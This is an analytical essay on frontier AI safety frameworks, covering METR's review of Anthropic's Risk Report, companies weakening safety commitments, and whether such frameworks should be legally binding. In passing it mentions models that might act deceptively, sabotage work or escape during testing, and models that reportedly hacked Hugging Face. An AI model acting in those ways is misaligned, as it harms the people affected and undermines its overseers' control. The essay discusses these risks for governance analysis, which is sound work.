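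The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has campaigned for a pause in advanced AI development, publishes the AI Safety Index, which combines both kinds of evidence. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, ranging from safety frameworks and information sharing to current harms. The panel used public material and the companies' answers to a survey. In the latest edition, published in July 2026, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

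The institute also concluded that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Anthropic had dropped its unconditional promise to pause less than five months earlier, in version 3.0 of its RSP, but it still ranked first, with only a C+. The index covers much more than that promise, so readers cannot tell from a company's rank whether it has kept a particular commitment.

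Document scoring is good at detecting public changes and omissions, such as a missing framework, a late report or a deleted promise, but it cannot detect a safeguard that has silently failed. The public learned of a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers against chemical and biological misuse because the company disclosed it in its August 2026 Risk Report. The gap had lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). During those months, the published policy would have earned the same score whether or not the classifier worked.

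### METR's look inside Anthropic

The best-documented case of an outsider comparing a company's safety claims with its internal data concerns the same Risk Report. The outsider examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of their successors. Under the RSP, a large enough acceleration crosses the fourth threshold, which covers automated research.

In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the public text.

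In August, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as "low", though with less confidence because its models had outgrown its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes the company as writing that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. The article also reports that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

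METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, and internal surveys. It also held about fifteen interviews with key staff and compared the public Risk Report with the private version. On 5 November it published its conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

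METR also estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own benchmark index gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had published a lower figure, 1.7, with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. An estimate based only on public models would therefore have missed part of the acceleration.

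Some of the difference between the August report and the October estimate may be later progress, so the estimate alone does not prove that the report was wrong. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models, and Anthropic finished training two of them after the period covered by the report ended in July. The finding that the August report understated the acceleration rests on METR's comparison with the private version and other internal data, which outsiders cannot repeat.

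METR's estimates leave it unclear whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The RSP's July wording requires progress twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace before such help. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, 80 percent of the increase is 0.8, so the pace without AI would be 1.2. The new pace would then be only 1.67 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which fails the first test, although it just passes the second if the old pace was the fastest sustained one. If the pace instead rose to 3, the same share gives 1.4 without AI and a ratio of 2.14 (3 ÷ 1.4), which passes both tests. METR's range includes both results.

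The index also calls for caution because it relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave very little weight to the largest figures, which came from informal polls in which staff said the latest model made them about twelve times as productive. Staff answered those polls quickly, and speeding up an employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

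Some people at METR draw a stronger conclusion from the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who discussed her colleagues' report and concluded that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

Anthropic reached the same result in a different way. It warned investors about the threshold on 2 November, three days before METR published. In the same filing it admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately, which UA.News reported. On 10 November it amended the filing again and announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows a finding on that basis, and relying on it meant Anthropic could declare the threshold met without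 conceding that its August assessment had been mistaken.

The public record does not show how much METR influenced that decision. Anthropic had been discussing the data with METR for weeks and had seen the report before publication, so the order of the announcements proves little. Anthropic had invited the scrutiny itself. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an external review.

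Anthropic also controlled what the public could read. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether a conclusion depended on them, but it could not overrule them. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

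This is much better evidence than a score based on documents, but it covers only one section of one company's report. The public also still has to trust METR for much of it.

### Have all three leading developers walked back commitments?

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, alleges that all three leading developers have "walked back or worked around" their own safety promises in the past two years. ARI wants binding federal standards, and the claim supports its case. ARI gives no examples and no company's reply, so the claim has to be checked against incidents documented elsewhere.

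Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause, and before that it dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in full before reaching ASL-3. It disputes the significance of these changes more than the fact that it made them. Anthropic called the ASL-4 promise outdated. On the pause promise, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who welcomed more flexible responses in place of "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

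The case against Google is weaker. On 25 March 2025 the company gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, but it took about three weeks to publish a model card, which describes a model's testing and limits. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had described the release as experimental, and it told Time that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks. Whether Google broke a commitment depends on whether giving the public access to a model counts as releasing it when the developer calls it experimental. Abandoning the pledge on weapons is a clearer retreat, but that pledge was part of Google's general AI principles, not its safety framework, which the company's amendments have mostly made stricter.

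OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, so "walked back" is fair, even though it has since added stricter rules. The allegation that it worked around a commitment concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026 and rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without safeguards its framework required against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging work. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue goals independently over long periods. It said it did not believe this model had shown such autonomy. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law, including California's Senate Bill 53.

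OpenAI's reading may well be what its staff originally intended. But the company wrote the ambiguous sentence, and the company itself decided what it meant when it had a model ready to release.

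## Should a company be free to weaken its own framework?

A developer that finds its framework inconvenient can reinterpret a sentence, as critics say OpenAI did, or change the text. Anthropic changed the text in version 3.0 of its RSP, which prompted the fullest debate so far about whether companies should have that power. Hardly anyone in the debate wants frameworks to stay fixed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses the company of breaking important promises, but adds that essentially nobody wants it to pause when pausing makes no sense, merely because it once said it would. The two sides disagree about what consequences a company should face for breaking a promise, and about whether the company itself should decide that the break is justified.

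### The case for discretion

Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, published a defence of it on the day it appeared. He thinks that he and others were wrong in 2023 to expect a model to cross a threshold at a recognisable moment, early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough to persuade governments to act. Anthropic's biology tests stayed ambiguous, and no such moment came. A company that had promised to stop at the threshold would have had to stop without being able to convince anyone else that it was necessary.

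A rigid rule can also lead a company to work on the wrong things. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic's staff focused on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, which slow the copying of model weights. Karnofsky calls the results mixed. The company built up its security capacity faster than it otherwise would, but he is not sure that strong protection for the weights was better than a less impressive defence against many kinds of attack.

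Karnofsky expected the next level to be much worse. People at Anthropic generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached certain abilities, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time, short of pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that it would have a similar effect. He did not think Anthropic should do either on its own.

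Burdensome rules may also distort a company's reports about its own risks. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. With less at stake, the company could describe its risks more candidly. The argument is good in principle, but the early record is poor. Anthropic wrote its August 2026 Risk Report under the new policy, and METR still found that the public version understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

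Pausing alone is also a problem. Karnofsky predicts that if Anthropic stopped now to raise the alarm, it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that American labs and policymakers similarly feared a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China. Amodei argues that Anthropic can do more to move other companies towards better practices when it leads, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

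If all this is right, Anthropic had three options, according to Williams and Freund. It could keep the promise and fall behind. It could keep the promise and rely on its escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and disclose more. Williams and Freund prefer the third option. Their view of version 3.0 was rather negative at first but improved as they studied it.

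### Was the pause ever a firm promise?

As written, Anthropic's promise was conditional from the start. The company always reserved the right to revise its policy, and the first version also allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote the policy's example, a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the second version, Anthropic widened this exception into the clause about less careful rivals.

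Anthropic's employees did not always present it that way. In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, accused the critic of not having read the policy and quoted the passage "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange and also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure and says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Amodei was more measured but still reassuring. At an event whose transcript the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) published, when the company's models were still at the second safety level, he said its commitments had held up pretty well "so far, fingers crossed".

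Hubinger now says he claimed only that the text was clear about where the lines were, not that they would stay there. Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. His earlier writing mentioned escape clauses, but he wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

Both sides can find support in the documents. But a right to revise usually lets a company correct thresholds and safeguards as knowledge improves, and few readers would have taken it as a warning that the company might remove the central promise. Williams and Freund agree with most of Anthropic's reasons for the change but fault the company for letting people believe the promise was binding.

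### The case against discretion

According to Mowshowitz, many people who worried about AI accepted Anthropic's continued development of stronger models because they believed the RSP would force it to stop if the safeguards fell behind. Some of them decided on that basis whether to support the company. He quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Bloom writes that when Anthropic did push it, the RSP became the new reason to worry less, and that now the RSP has been weakened too. Karnofsky accepts that such accounts probably contain some truth, but says he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it.

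A company may be right to break a promise and still have to answer for it. Habryka calls Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it. He also thinks others should hold Anthropic to account for having made the promise, partly because it benefited from the trust the promise earned.

A broader objection is that a promise doesn't restrain a company that can drop it once it becomes too hard to keep. Karnofsky's account of the ASL-3 filters is the best evidence against this. To block dangerous biological requests reliably, Anthropic needed help from many departments with other priorities, and had to keep the filters running even when they wrongly blocked paying customers. He believes the company would not have managed it without something like the RSP. The policy was also hard to change, since he began pushing for the rewrite a year before it appeared.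 A company can evidently do difficult things because of a promise it is free to amend. But Anthropic kept this promise while the burden was bearable, and withdrew it when keeping it was expected to require a pause of perhaps several years, which was the kind of situation that mainly worried the critics.

The company also judges its own case. Mowshowitz expects that "you should see one of the other guys" will become an excuse for going ahead with almost any model when stopping would be costly. In a follow-up post, he concludes that the new policy rests on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic is also now a listed company, and The Straits Times describes pressure from investors to keep releasing the models it needs to stay competitive. Amodei himself writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that "no one should trust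 self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Many developers modelled their frameworks on the RSP, and Williams and Freund fear that some will cite version 3.0 as a reason to weaken their own promises without adding Anthropic's new disclosures. They also think Anthropic could have made less demanding binding commitments, such as guaranteeing a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals.

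### What Anthropic has done with its freedom

Discretion also lets a company be stricter than its rules require, and Anthropic has sometimes used it that way. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed version 3.0 among the company's retreats. Amodei replied that the change was necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices the company had made that year (his reply is reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). For example, Anthropic first had models of its powerful Mythos class in February but did not release them generally until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Until then, only selected partners could use them, for defensive work. Amodei estimates that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting.

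Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced in November, is a second case. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that a "six-week delay is very substantial" among American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

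These episodes weaken the claim that a company can't afford to hold back alone. Anthropic gave up months of a lead and still had a record-breaking stock market debut. But it chose the length of each delay, and the critics doubt that it would choose one long enough to matter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) ridicules the company's 14-day waiting period. He supposes that, once AI systems are improving themselves, the decisive level of capability might be six generations of models away, in which case the waits would add only 84 days in total.

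### A worked example with two developers

Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, has a rival called Marwick. Each has a new model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and each needs three more months to finish its safeguards. Suppose releasing either model without safeguards adds a 4 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe during the year. The total risk is then 8 in 1,000 if both companies release now and close to zero if both wait.

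If Larkfield waits alone, some of the people who would have misused its model will use Marwick's instead. If three quarters of them switch, 3 of Larkfield's 4 chances in 1,000 remain. Larkfield also loses income that pays for safety research, and Marwick is under less pressure to be careful. If these effects add another 2, the total is 9 in 1,000 (4 + 3 + 2), slightly worse than if Larkfield had released. If only a quarter switch, the total is 7 (4 + 1 + 2), and waiting alone has reduced the risk.

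The numbers are invented, but they show that Anthropic's argument depends on the type of risk. It works best for misuse, where an attacker can switch to another company's model. It works less well for accidents, such as a model escaping during its own developer's tests. Marwick's carelessness doesn't replace the accident risk that Larkfield avoids, so Larkfield removes all 4 of its chances by holding back, and the total falls to 6.

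The argument also assumes that Marwick has a comparable model. If Larkfield is far ahead, attackers have no comparable model to switch to. Mowshowitz raises this objection to version 3.0. The old escape clause applied only if a less careful rival reached a threshold. Under the new policy, Anthropic can be the first to pass one, limited only by its narrow promise to delay when it has a clear lead.

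The companies will decide whether to wait based on how much they stand to earn. The table shows each company's profit for the year in millions of dollars, with Larkfield's first.

| | Marwick waits | Marwick releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield waits** | 600, 600 | 100, 800 |
| **Larkfield releases now** | 800, 100 | 400, 400 |

Larkfield earns more by releasing, whether Marwick waits (800 instead of 600) or releases (400 instead of 100). Marwick faces the same choice, so both release and earn 400 each, although each would have earned 600 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Larkfield kept an unconditional promise to wait, Marwick would still release and earn 800, while Larkfield would earn 100.

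A conditional promise can work better. Suppose Larkfield promises to wait as long as Marwick waits, and to release as soon as Marwick does. Marwick can no longer get 800. It gets 600 if both wait and about 400 if both release, so it prefers to wait.

For this to work, each company must be able to see what the other is doing, and Marwick must believe Larkfield's promise, which is harder. Once Marwick has agreed to wait, Larkfield can earn 800 by amending its promise and releasing first. If Larkfield is free to amend whenever it likes, and has done so before, Marwick has good reason to release now. The freedom to amend protects Larkfield from a foolish promise, but it also prevents Larkfield from making a useful promise that Marwick would believe.

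Companies could solve part of the problem by letting outsiders monitor them. In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier developer give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. He called this the key step for verifying any agreement to slow down, and argued that a coordinated slowdown would let developers keep their commercial advantage. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want one that included every relevant party.

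Karnofsky doubts that the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the example, Marwick might expect to win an open race and value it at 700 instead of 400. Under Larkfield's conditional promise, Marwick would then get 600 for waiting and 700 for releasing, so it would release.

A penalty that binds both companies can work even then. Suppose a regulator fines any company $400 million for releasing without safeguards. If Marwick waits, Larkfield now earns $400 million by releasing (800 − 400) and $600 million by waiting. If Marwick releases, Larkfield earns nothing by releasing too (400 − 400) and $100 million by waiting. So Larkfield waits in either case. Marwick knows this, so it expects $600 million from waiting and $400 million from releasing, and it waits too. The companies don't need to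 trust each other, but both must expect the regulator to collect the fine.

The size and likelihood of the fine matter a great deal. If Marwick expects only a one-in-four chance of paying, the expected fine is $100 million, and releasing while Larkfield waits is worth 700 again. California's maximum of $1 million would barely change the figures. If the fine applied only to Larkfield, Larkfield would wait while Marwick took the market. Amodei has similarly argued that a single company's retreat from a voluntary agreement is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

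### Which reasons justify a looser rule?

A company may loosen its framework because of competition, because it has learned something about a risk or a safeguard, or because it wants to avoid a cost.

The best of these reasons for weakening a framework is new evidence that a danger is smaller than the company feared. If a good trial found that novices with a model got no closer to making a weapon than novices with a search engine, a rule aimed at novices would waste effort. Ambiguous results, like Anthropic's in biology, justify designing better tests but not accepting more risk.

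Evidence about a safeguard can justify a rule that looks weaker. Amodei says Anthropic's biological filters block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point. If Anthropic built a filter that stopped the same attacks but blocked far fewer legitimate requests, it should be free to delete a rule requiring the old one, because nobody would be less safe.

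Cost is a weaker reason. Karnofsky wants companies to get as much risk reduction as they can per unit of "business pain", because expensive measures with small benefits can provoke a backlash against the whole effort. That supports moving money from a poor safeguard to a better one, but not keeping the money, since most of the people who would bear the extra risk are outside the company and have no say in the decision.

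Competition can justify a looser rule only while holding back would shift the danger to a rival without reducing it, so the exception should end when the rival improves its safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic instead changed its starting point. Under the old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

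Outsiders will often struggle to tell which reason for an amendment was decisive. Anthropic cited evidence, competition and cost together to justify version 3.0 of its framework. In the same version, it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explanation. Williams and Freund could only suggest that the company might now consider such a catastrophe unlikely.

Some of a company's reasons for weakening its framework are easier to check than others. Independent testers can attack an old filter and a new one and compare the results. Evidence about a model's dangers is harder to examine. For example, METR needed eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data to assess one section of one report. Rivals' releases are public, but many of their safeguards are not. Cost is the easiest reason to disguise, because a company can say that an expensive safeguard doesn't work.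 An outsider may never learn the company's motive, but with enough access could judge whether the stated evidence would justify the change even if the company had nothing to gain from it.

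## Should safety frameworks be made legally binding?

A fine could persuade both Larkfield and Marwick to wait, but a legislature would first have to decide what rule the fine enforces. It could require each company to follow whatever framework the company writes. It could also have the government set minimum content for every framework, such as particular tests or a limit on acceptable risk. Or it could leave frameworks voluntary and rely on public pressure.

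### Who supports which approach

The Trump administration has mostly favoured voluntary arrangements. CSIS recounts that the White House considered government review of the most capable models before release because Anthropic's Mythos model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. But the order it issued in June 2026 only set up a voluntary scheme. The administration does want a national AI law, but a light one that would override state laws.

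Wildeford defends voluntary commitments as a first stage. Airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and those practices later became the basis for federal aviation rules. He thinks lawmakers should see that a practice works before making it compulsory. But he doubts that AI will allow as much time as aviation did, and expects governments to need binding rules earlier than usual.

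California's Senate Bill 53 binds companies to their own safety frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described this duty unflatteringly to Fortune (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). He said a company need only adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it, and can change it as needed. Anthropic saw the same flexibility as a strength. When it endorsed the bill, the company praised its reliance on disclosure and contrasted it with the technical mandates in an earlier California bill, which the governor had vetoed.

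In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that SB 53 holds developers to their own commitments but calls "mere transparency" insufficient. Anthropic has since moved closer to that view, proposing in June 2026 that frontier developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced them, and answer to a government agency with authority to act on the results (Anthropic, 2026).

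OpenAI has changed its position more. It lobbied against Senate Bill 53 in 2025, but OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposed a national framework based on the state laws, with a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. In August, OpenAI said California's law should go further, according to Fortune (2026).

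### Enforced self-regulation

The idea of binding a company to rules it wrote itself is much older than frontier AI. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, set out a version of it in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). He thought industry-wide government rules were often too crude for any particular company and too slow to change. Under his scheme, each company would write rules for its own circumstances and submit them to a regulator, which could send them back if they were too lax. Breaking the approved rules would be an offence, and an internal compliance group would monitor the company and report to the regulator if managers overruled it.

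California adopted only part of this scheme and does not require an official to approve a developer's rules. Under Braithwaite's version, Larkfield would have needed the regulator's consent to soften its security promise days before a release.

Braithwaite anticipated that companies would try to write rules that let them evade the spirit of the law. He also worried about the cost of approving separate rules for every company. That would be a serious problem in an industry with thousands of factories, but only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks. An agency could read all of them, though judging them would require scarce expertise.

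Cary Coglianese and David Lazer developed a related idea in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which distinguishes three points at which a government can intervene. A government can prescribe what a company does, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney. It can set a result, such as a maximum level of pollution, and let the company decide how to achieve it. Or it can require the company to plan, by identifying its own hazards and writing procedures to control them. Coglianese and Lazer called this last approach management-based regulation, and food safety rules often use it.

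They argued that requiring plans makes most sense when companies differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all, and when regulators cannot easily measure the result. Frontier AI fits the second condition well, because regulators cannot measure a small chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. It fits the first less well, because the leading developers build rather similar systems. The better argument for flexibility is that the right tests and safeguards change within months.

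### What happened in other industries

Purely voluntary schemes have a discouraging precedent. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the American chemical industry created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) found that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. The paper suggested that, without penalties, poor performers could join for the reputation and carry on as before.

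In the 1990s, fourteen American states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions, usually without requiring them to carry out the plans. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere and found that the planning requirements cut toxic releases by roughly 30 percent, though the effect faded after about six years. Outsiders could see whether a plan had worked because factories already had to report their releases publicly, but nobody publishes comparable figures for catastrophic AI risk.

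What inspectors check also matters. California has required employers to run injury prevention programmes since 1991. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (John Mendeloff and colleagues, 2012) found that injuries fell by more than 20 percent in the two years after inspectors cited an employer for substantive failures, such as failing to train workers or correct hazards. But inspectors usually cited employers only for problems with the written programme. The researchers concluded that the programme could prevent injuries if inspectors checked what employers actually did.

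Even a company that sincerely wants to be safe can end up with a safety system that exists mainly on paper. In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009), Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair studied Australian mining companies whose head offices had adopted elaborate safety systems. At mines where workers distrusted management, people complied only superficially and the systems did little good.

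These studies concern frequent harms that researchers can count, so their percentages do not transfer to AI, but their warning about paperwork does. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) raises the same concern about Senate Bill 53, objecting that developers have to describe what they do but not prove that it works. Checking only that each developer had posted a framework would be like the least useful kind of workplace inspection in California.

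### The case for codification

One argument for making safety frameworks legally binding is that it would put rivals on equal terms. Safeguards can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead in August 2026. A competitor that skips such monitoring can spend the money on its next model.

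But binding each company to its own framework would do little to equalise costs between companies. If OpenAI promised this monitoring and Marwick did not, the law would make only OpenAI pay for it. Both would have to pay only if the law set minimum content for every framework. Williams and Freund made a similar argument about Anthropic soon after it published version 3.0 of its RSP. They wrote that if the company could not act alone because its rivals would not follow, it should be pressing harder for strong regulation, and that its efforts seemed to fall short of what its own argument called for. Anthropic published its proposal for an agency with real authority about three months later.

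Codification could also preserve promises when a company changes its leaders, owners or plans. Anthropic made this argument in December 2025, when it wrote that Senate Bill 53 would ensure that companies could not quietly abandon their transparency practices as models improved or competition grew. But a new chief executive at Larkfield could still remove a costly promise publicly. The publicity might deter some executives, but Anthropic openly ended its unconditional pause. A promise is much safer if it is part of a legal minimum, because then only the government can remove it.

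The third argument concerns negligence lawsuits. The people harmed have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, which courts often judge by what similar companies do. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that Wildeford describes, applies existing negligence law to AI developers. A developer might be liable, for example, if it carelessly built a system that created a damaging computer worm. If most developers promised to test for that danger and one did not, the victims' lawyers could use the others' frameworks as evidence against it.

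Lawyers can already cite voluntary frameworks as evidence of industry practice, so this use is a weak reason to make frameworks compulsory. Codification would help mainly by ensuring that every large developer published a framework. But if it led companies to promise less, it could lower the standard that courts infer from industry practice.

### Objections and replies

Critics of codification fear that legislators will freeze immature practices into law. For example, Anthropic doubled its original three-month testing interval after about a year, but a legislature that had copied the rule might have needed much longer to correct it. Wildeford cites America's National Environmental Policy Act as a more general warning, because full reviews under it can take four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects.

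A law that binds companies to their own frameworks mostly avoids this problem, because companies can amend the frameworks. A law that sets minimum content for frameworks could avoid much of it by requiring thorough tests before release and leaving the choice of tests to guidance that an agency can revise. Waiting until practice matures is also risky. Wildeford recalls that the collapse of a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people in 1911 and led to the state's first dam safety law. Legislators can learn from a local disaster like that, but may not get the chance to apply the lessons of a catastrophe on the scale that AI developers describe.

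Leading companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. When OpenAI called for a stronger California law, an expert told Fortune that the request might protect the company's head start by hindering competitors. It might also improve OpenAI's image with regulators and investors after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face the month before. The danger to small competitors is limited for now, because California exempts them from its heavier duties.

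The risk that incumbents will weaken binding rules is a greater concern than the risk that they will use them to exclude competitors. CSIS found that the state bills with the heaviest duties failed, while those that matched existing industry practice became law. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluations, then removed the requirement. Analysts for the California State Assembly record that amendments to Senate Bill 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. Others lobbied too, so companies were not responsible for every concession. But the record suggests that incumbents are at least as likely to benefit from a weak minimum standard as from a demanding one.

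A disclosure law places a modest burden on companies of this size, although the burdens of several laws would add up. OpenAI covers California's law and the EU's code of practice in one document, which suggests that the two overlap considerably. Compulsory safeguards would burden companies far more than compulsory documents, because they can delay a release or consume computing power. That is a reason to choose safeguards carefully, but only a weak argument against making companies keep the promises they have already chosen to make.

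Competition with China is the most politically powerful objection. CSIS describes winning the AI race, particularly against China, as the central aim of the Trump administration's AI policy. A rule that stopped American companies from releasing models while Chinese companies continued could shrink the United States' lead. But the administration's AI Action Plan also calls for preventing the theft of advanced technology, and a duty to secure model weights would serve that aim, because a rival that steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that could halt development and weakest against rules on security and disclosure.

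### The separate legal documents

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had one document to comply with the law and another for their voluntary promises. The split matters because a company that can choose which promises go into the binding document can keep others voluntary.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before Senate Bill 53 took effect. It said this document would be its framework under the law, while the RSP would remain its voluntary policy, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements. Two months later it rewrote the RSP and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The RSP also contains Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development and its promise to submit some Risk Reports to outside experts. California law requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but this duty covers those promises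 only to the extent that the compliance framework repeats them, unless a prosecutor could persuade a court that the RSP counts as a framework too.

The compliance framework is broader in the range of risks it covers. Anthropic (2026) said in July that it covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and radiological and nuclear threats, none of which has a threshold in the RSP. Anthropic had dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the RSP in February, so the law appears to have preserved a precaution that the voluntary policy no longer included.

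The contrast is clearer at OpenAI. The table compares version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company began rewriting in August 2026, with the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
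| Main risk areas | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Model reaches the highest level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No promise to halt development; no deployment while risk exceeds "acceptable levels" |
| Model reaches the "High" cyber level or its equivalent | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | "Appropriate" safeguards, with none specified for this level |
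| Measure of runaway self-improvement | For several months, each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | No measure of speed; levels compare the model with human experts |
| A rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements under certain conditions | No such clause |

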